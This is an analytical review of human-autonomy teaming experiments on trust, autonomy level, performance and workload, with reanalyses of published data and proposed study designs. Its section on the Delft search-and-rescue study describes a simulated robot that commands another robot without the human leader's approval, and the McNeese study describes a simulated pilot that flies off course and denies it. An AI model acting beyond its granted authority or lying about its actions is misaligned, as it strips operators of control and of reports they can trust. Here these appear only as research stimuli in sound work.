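The other citation, *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2021), is used to support the point that trust can change regardless of team performance. Trust did fall over time in all the teams in that study, but it was also lower in the low-performing ones. The study grouped teams by performance, so its results don't directly show how trust varies with the level of autonomy.

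Two features of the design would have kept differences in trust small even if autonomy matters. Participants knew the drones' approximate reliability before they started, which gave them a reason to rate every condition alike. Five minutes with four errors also gave them very little experience from which to form a new opinion.

### The excluded participants and a second analysis

Rebensky and colleagues excluded eight of the 49 people who finished. Two had limited English, and the other six were outliers on the trust measures themselves, with average trust ratings or photograph counts at least two standard deviations from the mean. Even if nothing were wrong with anyone's answers, this outlier rule would remove about four of the 47 people left after the language exclusions by chance, assuming both measures followed a bell curve and were unrelated.

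Researchers disagree about when such exclusions do harm. *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis* warns that removing outliers separately within each experimental condition produces too many false positives. The drone experiment seems to have avoided that mistake by using each person's average. But Karch (2023) shows that even exclusions made without regard to the hypothesis almost always bias estimates and invalidate confidence intervals.

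The direction of any bias is hard to guess here. The experiment compared each participant with herself across conditions, so removing someone whose trust was high or low throughout need not change the differences between conditions. It would change them if such people react unusually to autonomy. For example, a participant who distrusts the drones from the start might mind more than others when they start acting without her approval.

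A later analysis probably included these six people. Ficke's 2023 master's thesis, *The Examination of Factors that Influence Trust in a Multi-Agent Team Context*, used 188 missions by 47 people, which is how many people remain if only the two with limited English are excluded. Ficke was one of the original researchers, and the Gaming Research Integration for Learning Lab, which developed the simulator, lists the thesis among the project's publications. In Ficke's regression, the advice and consent levels of autonomy were both associated with significantly lower trust, as was higher workload. People who were more inclined to trust technology, and those whose missions went better, trusted the drones more.

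This is compatible with the published result because the two analyses measured different things. The original test compared average trust between conditions, including the effects of everything else that changed with the condition. Ficke's regression estimated the effect of each condition at a given level of workload. Consent lowered workload by about seven points compared with manual, and lower workload was associated with higher trust. If having to confirm every label reduces trust while the lighter workload raises it, the two effects can cancel out, leaving average trust almost unchanged.

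If that finding held up, it would mean that autonomy does affect trust, but in two opposite directions. It needs more support than one regression. Autonomy itself changes workload, so comparing conditions at equal workload means comparing situations that seldom occurred. Four ratings by the same person also resemble each other, so the 188 missions aren't 188 independent observations. The different sample might also account for some of the change. The thesis does show that the absence of an effect depends on how one analyses the data.

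### The researchers' explanations

One of several explanations that Rebensky and colleagues offer for their trust results is wording. People may question a drone that "thinks" a soldier is an enemy but accept a label at face value if the drone has "marked" it. This could explain why participants second-guessed the drones under advice, and some did believe that the drones were more accurate under consent, although their accuracy was identical. But the menu changed along with the wording. Under advice, people had to choose a label themselves, sometimes against the drone's suggestion, and this alone could have made them dwell on its mistakes. The wording also applied to labels, whereas the manual photographs were of targets that the drones had failed to detect, so doubt about the labels would have had to spread to detection to produce the extra photographs. An experiment that used "marked" in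 both conditions would show whether the verb matters.

They next suggest that trust was similar at all four levels of autonomy because the drones never explained their choices. This is hard to assess, because it would be true only if explanations would have raised trust more at some levels than at others, and the experiment had no condition with explanations.

Complacency under veto has better support. Participants had the lowest workload under veto, but they corrected the fewest labels and found the fewest missed targets. An earlier drone experiment by Ruff and colleagues also found the best performance when the machine needed consent before acting. But complacency need not involve more trust. Under veto, participants had to look for wrong labels in a list of events already marked as solved, which takes more initiative than changing a label while confirming it. Some may have skipped this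 because they trusted the drones, and others because nothing on the screen prompted them to do it. Trust ratings were at most marginally higher under veto than under advice and consent, so they don't favour the first reason. Busy people can also leave an agent alone without trusting it, as Biros and colleagues found. One participant in the drone study described doing this under advice: without time to double-check, you just "have to trust the drone".

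A few participants said that having to go back over the drones' decisions under consent "reduces trust in the system", which the researchers read as a loss of control. These participants may have resented the work. They may also have trusted the drones less because reviewing every label showed them errors they would have been less likely to notice under veto. The simulator recorded which labels each participant corrected, so the existing data could help separate these explanations. If noticing errors lowers trust, participants who corrected more labels in a mission should have rated the drones lower after it, at any given level of autonomy.

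## Other experiments on autonomy level and trust

In an older drone experiment, *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had 12 people supervise one, two or four simulated aircraft under manual control, with a consent right and with a veto right. The decision aid was always right for some participants and right 95% of the time for others. Unlike Rebensky and colleagues, the researchers didn't tell participants how accurate the aid was.

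Operators performed clearly better with consent than with manual control or veto, plausibly because they didn't have to make each decision themselves but still reviewed every one. The effect of autonomy on trust ratings depended on the other conditions. Rebensky and colleagues gave everyone four drones of the same reliability, so they could have missed an effect that appears only with fewer drones or a more accurate aid. But the experiment comparing consent with veto had only 12 participants, split between two versions of the aid, which is too few to show reliably what such an effect looks like.

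Consent doesn't always give the best performance. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) compared four levels of decision support, the highest of which gave the operator a veto. One operator supervised four highly autonomous drones that had to destroy a set list of targets within a time limit. Veto gave the best results on several measures, but it also led the drones to destroy more friendly targets by mistake. Whether it was the best level therefore depends on how much weight is given to striking on time compared with avoiding friendly targets.

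Performance in that experiment was worst at an autonomy level that gave operators more help than the two lowest levels. It predicted when they would be overloaded and suggested ways to reduce the load. The predictions appeared on a timeline, which led operators to try to perfect the schedules of all four drones instead of dealing with the next few minutes. The poor performance came from the display and had little to do with who had the authority to act. Mitchell and colleagues measured performance, delays, workload and how well operators understood the situation, but not trust.

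In an experiment at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, Reynolds (2009), *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences*, gave pilots, air traffic controllers and a group from human factors either a consent right or a veto right over a simulated uncrewed aircraft. Performance, workload and grasp of the situation did not differ significantly between the rights or between the groups. The journal version, Liu, Reynolds and colleagues (2013), *Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences and Automation Management Strategies*, adds that no combination of right and experience stood out. These results are weak support at best for using novices in such studies. The experiment did not measure trust either.

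Consent did better than veto in one experiment. Veto did better in another but led to worse accidents, and neither did better in the third. If operators trust whichever arrangement seems to work, we shouldn't expect trust to rise or fall steadily with autonomy.

Trust might respond to autonomy for at least three reasons:

- **Performance seen:** operators judge the agent by the successes and mistakes they notice, and the level of autonomy changes what they notice.
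- **Perceived control:** operators trust an agent less when they feel less able to direct or stop it.
- **Agreement:** operators accept a level they have agreed to, whether high or low, and lose trust when the agent goes beyond it.

### Performance that improves with autonomy

Trust rose clearly with autonomy in an experiment with a robot arm. Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust in Teleoperated Trajectory*, asked 24 people to steer the arm, which stood in the next room, along a wavy line. Each attempt lasted ten seconds, and participants had to tap a rhythm on a keyboard at the same time. The system blended their steering with the robot's own:

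commanded position = *γ* × (robot's target) + (1 − *γ*) × (operator's input),

where *γ* is the robot's share of control. The main analysis compared a share of 0.2 with a share of 0.8. Participants knew that the level might change between rounds, but not which level they had. When the robot had the larger share, the average tracking error fell from 2.16 to 0.83 centimetres. Trust rose on a questionnaire and also on the single question "How much do you trust the robot?"

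Under this formula, tracking was almost certain to be better at the higher autonomy level. The robot's target was always the correct point on the line, so errors could come mainly from the operator's input, which made up 80% of the command at the low level and 20% at the high level. If participants had steered equally well at both levels and the arm had followed its commands exactly, the error would have fallen by three quarters, to 0.54 centimetres. It fell somewhat less, so either people steered worse when the robot had most of the control or the arm added a small error of its own. Either way, participants who got the more autonomous robot also saw much better results.

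Pan and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have been responding to the robot's better performance. This is likely, because the questionnaire asked only how reliable and capable the robot was. Participants who noticed the better tracking had good reason to give the robot a higher score, whatever they thought about sharing control.

They also report that people with larger tracking errors trusted the robot less (a correlation of −0.56, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation). This is limited evidence that trust follows the performance people see, because the calculation pools both autonomy levels. Errors were larger and trust was lower at the low level than at the high level. Judging by the effect sizes in the article, this difference alone would produce a correlation of about −0.43, even if tracking and trust were unrelated among people at the same level. The rest corresponds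 to a correlation of only about −0.3 within each level. At the low level, moreover, the tracking errors were mostly the participants' own, so those who trusted the robot less after tracking badly may have blamed it for their own steering.

The experiment counts against a simple version of perceived control. Participants' steering had four times as much weight at the low autonomy level, and they noticed the difference, since they rated the robot as less autonomous there, but they still trusted it less. Losing control may have reduced their trust somewhat, but the better tracking more than made up for it.

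### Less control over the same events

An experiment on perceived control should change what operators may decide but not what they see. *Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Andersson and Othman, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, came close to this. The 33 participants watched videos of an uncrewed ground vehicle on transport missions. A drone flew about ten seconds ahead of the vehicle and sent its own pictures. The vehicle stopped wherever a parked truck or a stack of logs might block the way. In one mission it then decided for itself what to do, and participants could only watch. In the other it asked them either to let it continue or to take manual control.

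Participants felt more responsible when the vehicle asked them to choose (3.85 against 2.94 on a seven-point scale). But they rated the system as more reliable when it didn't ask (5.15 against 4.66, p = 0.002), which suggests that having less control makes people think better of a system. Andersson and Othman offer two reasons for the higher rating. A vehicle that asks for help may seem less competent, and participants saw the vehicle get past the obstacle only in the mission where it didn't ask. In the other mission, each video ended as soon as they had chosen.

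Most of this difference probably has a simpler cause. In some videos, the drone's picture conflicted with the vehicle's view, for example by showing a truck across a road that was now clear. Splitting the reliability ratings by type of video gives a different result:

| Drone's picture and vehicle's view | Vehicle decides alone | Vehicle asks | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 6.58 | 6.38 | 0.17 |
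| Conflict | 3.01 | 2.93 | 0.77 |

Neither difference is significant, and both are much smaller than the overall gap of 0.49. The overall averages match these figures if the average for the vehicle that decided alone covers six agreeing videos and four conflicting ones, and the average for the vehicle that asked covers four of each. The vehicle that decided alone would then have scored higher largely because more of its videos, proportionally, were the easy, agreeing ones. With equal shares of each kind, the averages are 4.79 and 4.66, and the gap shrinks to 0.14.

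Perceived reliability therefore hardly depended on whether participants had a say, but it fell by about 3.5 points when the two vehicles' information conflicted. This fits an explanation based on observed performance much better than one based on perceived control. The evidence is limited because perceived reliability is only one part of trust, and Andersson and Othman asked about trust but reported no scores for it. Participants also never drove the vehicle, even when they chose to take over, so their sense of control may have been weak in both missions. Even when the vehicle asked them, they rated their own responsibility below the middle of the scale on average.

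### An agent that goes beyond its authority

*Put Words into Action* (Kroon, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, studied an agent that broke a promise about who would decide, which neither the robot arm nor the ground vehicle did. Thirty people each led a simulated search-and-rescue team with two robots. RescueBot searched by itself and could make some decisions alone, while HelperBot followed the human and carried out orders. The human decided when HelperBot should assist RescueBot, and at first RescueBot always asked the human.

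After about four minutes, RescueBot ordered HelperBot to assist it without asking. Kroon designed this order to involve performance and morality as little as possible, since the robots were still removing obstacles or rescuing victims. RescueBot then promised to do better. For half the participants, it also lowered its autonomy, making recommendations where it had previously announced decisions. These participants got a button that could forbid RescueBot from calling on HelperBot.

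| Average trust score | After 2 minutes | After RescueBot acted without asking | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise only | 66.3 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| Promise and lower autonomy | 63.8 | 61.7 | 55.1 |

Trust fell significantly over the mission, and offering lower autonomy made no significant difference. Average trust fell further in the group that got more control, although it should have recovered most there if perceived control were the main influence. Kroon suggests that the button may have kept reminding people of what RescueBot had done.

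However, the gap between the groups after the offer may be due to chance. Both groups of 15 had the same experience up to the second measurement, yet one lost 6 points of trust and the other lost 2. The gap after the offer was about the same size. Changes in trust varied so much between participants that the experiment could reliably detect only a gap of about 12 points in recovery, roughly three times the average loss by the second measurement. Even if lower autonomy had restored all of the lost trust, the experiment would probably have missed the effect.

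It's also unclear how much of the fall in trust came from RescueBot's unapproved order. Every participant experienced the order, so there was no comparison group. Trust fell by about 4 points between the first two measurements and by about as much again afterwards, when RescueBot had stopped overstepping. Other things were going wrong by then. The simulation slowed down until each step took more than a second instead of about a tenth of one. When participants missed a robot's question or answered with the wrong command, the robot waited. Several participants complained that they didn't know what the robots were doing.

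The participants' comments don't show whether control or agreement mattered more. One felt that "control could be taken from me at any time", partly because the robots sometimes went quiet. Another didn't think full control was necessary as long as the robots kept reporting what they did, but would have liked to keep HelperBot when RescueBot took it. A third said the robots had followed every decision, so this participant either didn't mind the unapproved order or hadn't noticed it, in which case the broken agreement couldn't have reduced their trust.

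Of the 15 participants given extra control through the button, six never pressed it. The other nine used it at least once to forbid RescueBot from calling on HelperBot, but eight of them later lifted the ban, and only four had it in place at the end. Most of the 15 were therefore willing to let RescueBot keep the authority it had abused, although their trust scores had fallen. They may have forgiven it, or they may just have needed the obstacles cleared.

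### Designs that can separate the explanations

Together, these experiments favour the explanation that trust follows the performance operators see, mainly because trust rose in the robot-arm experiment as participants lost control. But none of them isolates a single explanation. In the robot-arm experiment, performance changed along with control. In the Delft experiment, RescueBot's order reduced the human's control and broke the agreement at the same time. Rebensky and colleagues kept the drones' reliability equal across autonomy levels, but the number of drone mistakes that operators noticed was not equal.

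The robot-arm experiment could separate the effects of control and performance on trust if the robot were less accurate. The researchers could add a random error of about 2.6 centimetres to the robot's target, unrelated to the operator's own errors. Most of that error would reach the arm when the robot has 80% of the control, and little of it when the robot has 20%. Tracking would then be about equally poor at both levels, so if trust still differed, tracking quality couldn't be the reason. However, the robot would cause most of the error at the high level and the operator would cause most of it at the low level, so people who can tell who is at fault might trust the more autonomous robot less for that reason alone.

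A simpler change would be enough for the drone experiment. After each mission and before the trust questionnaire, the software could show operators every label the drones got wrong. If trust under veto is higher only because mistakes stay hidden, the difference should then disappear. The ground-vehicle experiment needs a similar fix, with the same mix of videos in both missions and the same ending whether or not the participant had a say.

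Testing agreement requires two groups of operators who see an agent do the same thing when only one group has accepted it beforehand. The Delft mission could do this with three groups:

| Group | What operators accept at the start | What RescueBot does after four minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Asks as agreed | It will ask before using HelperBot | Asks, then uses HelperBot |
| Acts as agreed | It may use HelperBot without asking | Uses HelperBot without asking |
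| Breaks the agreement | It will ask before using HelperBot | Uses HelperBot without asking |

The "acts as agreed" and "breaks the agreement" groups see the same action and have equally little control over it, so a difference in trust between them would suggest that the agreement matters. The "asks as agreed" and "acts as agreed" groups both get what they accepted but differ in control, so comparing them would test the effect of control. If only performance matters, all three groups should trust RescueBot about equally. RescueBot would have to ask for permission at a moment when nearly everyone says yes, because operators who refuse would see different events. Researchers should also ask operators how much control they felt they had, as some researchers do with language-model agents, and whether they noticed RescueBot acting without permission.

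Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the one at Delft. If trust varied as much as it did there, the experiment would need about 130 people in each group to detect a 4-point difference reliably.

Accepting an instruction at the start is also a weak form of agreement. A stronger test would let some operators choose the agent's level of autonomy and pair each of them with an operator who is assigned the same agent at the same level. Comparing operators who chose high autonomy with those who chose low autonomy wouldn't work, because people who already trust the agent are probably more willing to let it act alone.

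## Whether trust and performance move together

If operators' trust follows the performance they see, it should fall when an agent starts making mistakes and recover when the mistakes stop. Lee and Moray tested this in 1992 with a simulated pasteurisation plant, as described in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021). Participants controlled two pumps and a heater, each of which they could run by hand or leave to an automatic controller. They did 10 practice trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, rating their trust after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust had risen slowly while the pumps worked, and it dropped sharply after both faults.

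Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that the effects of a fault on trust spread over several trials. In Lee and Moray's model, trust after a trial depends on trust after the previous one, the plant's output and whether a fault occurred. For example, if a fault lowers trust by 2 points out of 10, and four-fifths of any loss carries over to the next trial, trust is still 1.6 points down after one good trial and about 1 point down after three.

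Trust can respond to an automated system's output or to its faults without responding to both. In 1996, Muir and Moray reported from a process-control simulation that any sign of incompetence in the automation lowered trust, even if it had no effect on the system's overall performance. Similarly, a coding agent that breaks a file and then repairs it may lose the programmer's trust even though the finished program works.

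### What one error costs

Yang and colleagues measured how much single errors lowered trust. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures, then did 40 trials in which they picked which of two pictures they had seen before. After answering, they got a computer's recommendation and could change their answer. They then saw whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the computer from 0 to 100. The computer was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew it made mistakes but not how often.

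| First answer | Recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A wrong recommendation lowered trust roughly three times as much as a correct one raised it. The size of these changes didn't depend significantly on the computer's reliability, but final trust did, averaging 57 at 70% reliability, 74 at 80% and 82 at 90%. Yang and colleagues conclude that trust ended lower with a less reliable computer simply because it made more errors.

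That is broadly right, but the steps can't have stayed the same size throughout. With a gain of 1.5 points for each correct recommendation and a loss of 4.3 for each wrong one, the average change at reliability *r* is

change per trial = 1.5*r* − 4.3(1 − *r*),

which is zero when *r* is about 74%. Over the 39 trials after the first rating, trust would fall by 9 points at 70% reliability and rise by 36 at 90%. The two groups would end 45 points apart, but the real gap was 25. Gains probably shrank as trust approached the top of the scale.

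The team's result also mattered. When participants had the right answer and the computer contradicted them, they lost more trust if they gave in and got the trial wrong (5.0 points) than if they stuck to their answer (3.7 points). Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, because the computer made the same mistake in both cases. But participants decided whether to give in, and probably did so more often when they trusted the computer, so they may have had more trust to lose on those trials.

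### Reliability that changes while trust doesn't

In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021), participants rated their trust in an automated car at each intersection. Here too, trust fell drastically once they saw that the car was imperfect, then recovered gradually over the following intersections if nothing else went wrong.

Gradual changes in reliability give less consistent results. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, had 80 people judge whether images contained more blue or orange, in a ratio of 51 to 49. An automated aid then gave its answer, and they could switch to it. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for half the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the rest. Trust stayed flat in both groups. But participants' final accuracy rose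 and fell with the aid's reliability, as did how often they switched to its answer when they disagreed with it.

People followed the better aid more often without trusting it more, perhaps because they didn't notice it was better. Nobody told them which answers were right, but they could still have switched more often when they were less sure of their own answers. Suppose someone gets 70% of images right alone. When a 50% reliable aid disagrees with her, she is right 70% of the time, and often fairly sure of her answer. When a 100% reliable aid disagrees, she is always wrong, and was probably guessing. She will switch to the aid's answer more often in the second case, even if her opinion of the aid is the same.

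In an earlier version of the experiment by Holland, Neyedli and others, accuracy also followed reliability, but trust fell in both groups, including the one whose aid was improving. Trust did rise when the aid started at 70%. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) tested whether a lack of feedback explained the fall by showing participants the correct answer after every trial. Trust still didn't follow reliability. People whose aid started at 100% trusted it more throughout, which suggests that first impressions set the level of trust. But the test of this difference has 452 degrees of freedom for 80 participants, so the analysis seems to have treated each person's six blocks of trials as if they came from different people. That would make the difference look more certain than it is.

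These flat ratings are hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' results. Trust in an aid that is wrong half the time should fall by more than a point per trial, and participants used such an aid for 50 trials in a row. Holland and colleagues asked for a rating only every ten trials, and they recruited people online, who may have moved the slider with little thought. Neither difference obviously explains so large a discrepancy.

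### Army drone operators and a less reliable aid

In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2021) tested 22 US Army drone operators with an average of six years' experience. Each operator spent an hour using the camera of a simulated Gray Eagle drone to search a busy civilian area for an important target. They also tried out an aid that raised an alert when it detected an enemy armoured personnel carrier, and had to confirm or deny each alert. The aid was 90% accurate for half of the operators and 70% accurate for the others.

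Neither of two trust questionnaires showed a difference between the groups. Based on earlier experiments, Wilson and colleagues had expected a gap of about one standard deviation, but they found one of less than 0.2. The pandemic had cut recruitment from the planned 34 people to 22. With 11 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 1.25 standard deviations or more, and it would usually have missed a gap half that size.

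Operators with the 90% aid did notice a difference, agreeing more that it analysed problems consistently. They also agreed more with the statement "When I am uncertain about a decision, I believe the system rather than myself", but a single statement is weak evidence when two whole questionnaires show no difference. The report therefore goes too far in concluding that the study supports accuracy as a key influence on trust. The report also found that accuracy mattered most to the most tired operators, but dividing 22 people by both accuracy and three levels of fatigue leaves fewer than four in each group on average.

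The task may have kept the effect small. Operators could check a report by pointing the camera at the spot, so a false alarm interrupted them only briefly. In Yang and colleagues' memory task, participants could not check the advice before they answered, and a wrong recommendation could make them fail the trial.

### What the meta-analyses measured

Wilson and colleagues expected a large effect partly because performance is among the strongest influences on trust in meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Hancock and colleagues (2011) found that a robot's performance affected trust more than the user's traits or the surroundings did. Schaefer and colleagues (2016) extended the analysis to automation in general and found that the machine's capability and behaviour mattered more than users' demographics or cognitive traits. Only users' attitudes, such as their confidence in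 the automation, had a comparable effect.

Schaefer and colleagues averaged the effects of every influence on trust in the studies they reviewed, so their figures don't isolate the effect of performance. The average effect was 0.48 standard deviations in 30 studies that compared groups or conditions, and the average correlation was 0.34 in 16 studies. A correlation of 0.34 leaves 88% of the variation in trust unexplained. A later meta-analysis of 65 articles on trust in AI again found that reliability significantly predicted trust.

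In this work, "performance" means how dependable, reliable and predictable the machine is. The evidence therefore bears on whether people trust better machines more, but it can't show whether operators in better-performing teams trust the machine more.

### Teams with a simulated agent as pilot

McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, looked at team performance directly. They put 44 people into 22 pairs, each with a navigator and a photographer, who worked with a pilot to photograph targets from a simulated drone. Participants believed the pilot was an artificial agent, but it was a trained experimenter using a restricted vocabulary. The pilot was a teammate with its own job, whereas the agents in the earlier experiments worked under an operator's supervision.

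Each team flew ten missions of up to 40 minutes, in two sessions one or two weeks apart. The researchers made displays fail and had the pilot misunderstand messages. In the last ten minutes of the tenth mission, they simulated a cyberattack in which the pilot flew towards enemy territory and denied doing so. Participants answered 25 questions about trust after the fourth mission and again after the tenth.

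The researchers then sorted the teams into low, medium and high performers by clustering those with similar average mission scores, efficiency at photographing targets and numbers of failures overcome. They left out two teams that had good scores but overcame few failures.

Both this article and the 2021 journal version report lower trust in the agent among low-performing teams. The 2019 data support this only weakly. The low-, medium- and high-performing groups did not differ significantly in their average over all 25 questions (p = 0.715). They differed on six individual questions, and only one of those was about the pilot. Participants answered on a five-point scale whether they would tell the pilot about their own mistakes on a critical task, even if they couldn't monitor what it did. Low performers averaged 3.31, medium 4.35 and high 3.79. Only the low and medium groups differed significantly,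 so the best teams weren't clearly more trusting than the worst.

Trust in the agent fell in all three groups, from 4.09 after the first session to 3.54 after the second, though the overall change between sessions narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). McNeese and colleagues suggest that a poor opinion formed in the first session carried over into the second. The cyberattack may be a better explanation, because participants filled in the second questionnaire soon after the pilot had given them false information about where it was going, and only 41% of teams overcame the attack. But what the article calls team trust fell even further, from 3.24 to 2.35, and an attack on the pilot doesn't obviously explain that. People may have rated everything lower after a second seven-hour day.

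McNeese and colleagues conclude in the journal version that trust may change over time "irrespective of team performance". Their grouping supports a narrower statement, that trust fell in teams with good and bad averages alike. It doesn't show whether any team's trust fell while its own scores improved. Invented numbers show why this matters:

| Team | Score, session 1 | Trust, session 1 | Score, session 2 | Trust, session 2 |
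|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 3.5 | 66 | 3.0 |
| Medium | 70 | 4.0 | 76 | 3.5 |
| High | 80 | 4.5 | 86 | 4.0 |

In each session of this example, teams with higher scores trust the agent more, and the correlation is perfect. Between sessions, however, every team's score rises by 6 points and its trust falls by half a point. This could happen if practice makes people better at the task and also shows them more of the agent's faults. A researcher who pooled all six pairs of score and trust values would get a correlation of 0.62 and might wrongly conclude that a team's trust will grow as it improves.

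### Soldiers with armed robotic vehicles

Soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, performed well in 2020 with robotic vehicles that they barely trusted. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports a live-fire trial in which four crews, eight soldiers in all, controlled armed robotic vehicles from inside crewed vehicles operated by four more soldiers. Each robotic-vehicle crew went through seven engagements. The Army's qualifying score is 70 points out of 100.

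The crews qualified in 23 of the 28 engagements. Two crews qualified in all seven of theirs, a third in six, and the least experienced crew in only three. But the soldiers' average ratings of the vehicles, on a scale from 1 to 7, were all below the neutral 4. The vehicles' operators rated their trustworthiness 1.57 on average, and the gunners rated it 3.50.

The difference is most likely because the soldiers did much of the work themselves. Brewer and colleagues found that the soldiers chose to perform many tasks manually even after substantial training. The vehicles were early prototypes with technical problems, and safety rules limited their speed in autonomous mode. The novice crew's low score came from slow target identification and slow firing, so it reflects the crew's skill more than the vehicles' autonomy. Gunners also rated the self-driving as problematic although they never used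 it, and may have taken that opinion from the operators beside them.

Four crews are too few for a correlation between trust and score, and Brewer and colleagues don't report one. The averages are also uncertain, because some of the eight soldiers probably answered more than once. The operators' averages are consistent with seven ratings and the gunners' with six. Still, a team in the trial succeeded with an agent it didn't trust, which makes it hard to argue that trust is necessary for good results.

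### Whether raising trust would raise performance

Designers and commanders often want operators to trust agents more. Brewer and colleagues warn that soldiers will leave equipment "in the box" if they think it unreliable, and McNeese and colleagues write that low trust causes performance problems. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Some change, such as better training or a clearer display, makes operators trust the agent more.
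2. Operators who trust the agent more give it more work and overrule it less.
3. The agent does that extra work better than the operators would have.
4. Operators who trust more also check less, but this costs less than the agent's extra work gains.

The pasteurisation experiments support the second premise. Muir and Moray found a strong correlation between operators' trust in the automation and their use of it. Lee's model, which combined trust, self-confidence and individual biases, accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in the use of the controllers, but how much of that was due to trust alone is unknown. Other things, including workload, can also make people rely on an agent. According to *Understanding Is Key*, a study of trust in a real-world automation system, participants in the pasteurisation simulations turned to unreliable automation during faults because they couldn't manage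 by hand.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the agent. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites a threshold of 70–75% reliability, below which an aid may leave people worse off than no aid. In Holland and colleagues' study, for example, the unreliable aid led participants to abandon correct answers, so trusting it more would have made them perform worse.

Even if trust and performance correlate, trust may not cause performance. McNeese and colleagues measured trust only after missions, so the teams already knew how those missions had gone. A team that has just lost its drone to the enemy has a reason to give the pilot a lower trust rating. The outcome bias reported by Yang and colleagues also suggests that results influence trust. McNeese and colleagues leave the question of cause open, but their data could help to answer it. If trust improves performance, teams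 that trusted the pilot more after the fourth mission should have done better in the next six than other teams with the same early scores.

A common cause could also produce the correlation. A more reliable agent both earns more trust and gets more decisions right, so trust and team performance would rise together even if trust didn't change how people worked. Holland and colleagues' participants did better with a better aid while their trust stayed flat. The common cause could also be the team itself, since two people who worked badly together might score low and give low ratings to everyone, including the pilot. Of the six questions on which McNeese and colleagues' groups differed, five were about the human teammate, and most of those answers also suggested that people in low-performing teams had less trust.

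Wilson and colleagues' method couldn't have separated these explanations even if it had worked. They tried to change trust by changing the aid's reliability, but a more reliable aid can improve results directly. A cleaner experiment would keep the agent the same and change only what operators believe about it. Researchers could tell half the operators, chosen at random, that the drones are right 95% of the time and the other half that they are right 80% of the time, when the true figure is 92% for everyone. If the first group trusted the drones more and scored higher, a difference in reliability couldn't explain the higher scores.

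Such an experiment might well find that trust helps some operators and harms others, because of the fourth premise. Muir and Moray found that operators monitored automation less the more they trusted it, and Lee found that they checked untrusted automation more often. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention Allocation* started from similar signs in eye-movement data. In terms of the earlier formula for team performance, more trust lowers both the share of correct decisions that the operator overturns (*s*) and the share of errors that she corrects (*c*). Team performance improves only if

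*r* × (fall in *s*) > (1 − *r*) × (fall in *c*).

At 92% reliability, a drop of one percentage point in *s* matters as much as a drop of 11.5 points in *c*, compared with only 2.3 points at 70% reliability. The table shows the results for three invented cases in which extra trust lowers *c* from 0.5 to 0.2.

| Reliability | Correct decisions overturned | Team performance before | Team performance after |
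|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | Falls from 10% to 2% | 86.8% | 91.8% |
| 92% | None, before or after | 96.0% | 93.6% |
| 70% | Falls from 10% to 2% | 78.0% | 74.6% |

More trust helps the operator in the first row, because she had been rejecting good decisions. The operator in the second row had not been doing that, so more trust only makes her miss more errors. In the third row, the agent makes so many errors that the harm from checking less outweighs the benefit of rejecting fewer good decisions.

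The calculation also gives every mistake equal weight. If missing an error does more than about three times as much harm as overturning a correct decision, extra trust does more harm than good even in the first row. The drone operator might send the convoy by a longer road after overturning a correct label, but might send it past an enemy after failing to notice that the drone had wrongly labelled that enemy a friend.

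## How workload separates what operators do from what they say

Checking takes attention, so a busy drone operator may accept a label she doubts. In a quiet mission, she may open every photograph, even those from a drone she trusts. She could behave very differently in the two missions and still give the drones the same trust rating after both.

A heavier workload pushes operators towards whichever response takes the least effort, so whether they accept more of an agent's decisions depends on the interface. If they have a veto, the easiest response is to do nothing, which lets the agent's decision stand. An operator who has to read a recommendation and then enter it herself can save effort by ignoring it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes earlier research in which people took less advice from algorithms when the advice was harder to process.

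### Suspicious operators who accepted the advice anyway

In the Air Force thesis *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, Daly (2002) varied trust and workload separately. Biros supervised the thesis, so it is probably the source of the 2004 article in which Biros, Daly and Gunsch reported that a higher workload increased reliance on automation.

Forty participants played weapons directors, who guide fighter aircraft from a radar plane. Software recommended where to send each aircraft. Directing an aircraft by hand took at least three mouse clicks and some positioning on the map. Accepting a recommendation took one click, and a single menu command accepted all the current ones. Half the participants read beforehand that an enemy attack had taken the system down for a time and that its recommendations might now be unreliable. Within each group, half had about 2.5 times as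 many aircraft to handle as the other half. The software worked the same way for everyone. Afterwards, participants answered seven questions about trust.

| Briefing | Task load | Trust (1 to 6) | Recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Low | 4.72 | 82% |
| No attack | High | 4.90 | 84% |
| Attack | Low | 3.54 | 42% |
| Attack | High | 3.38 | 62% |

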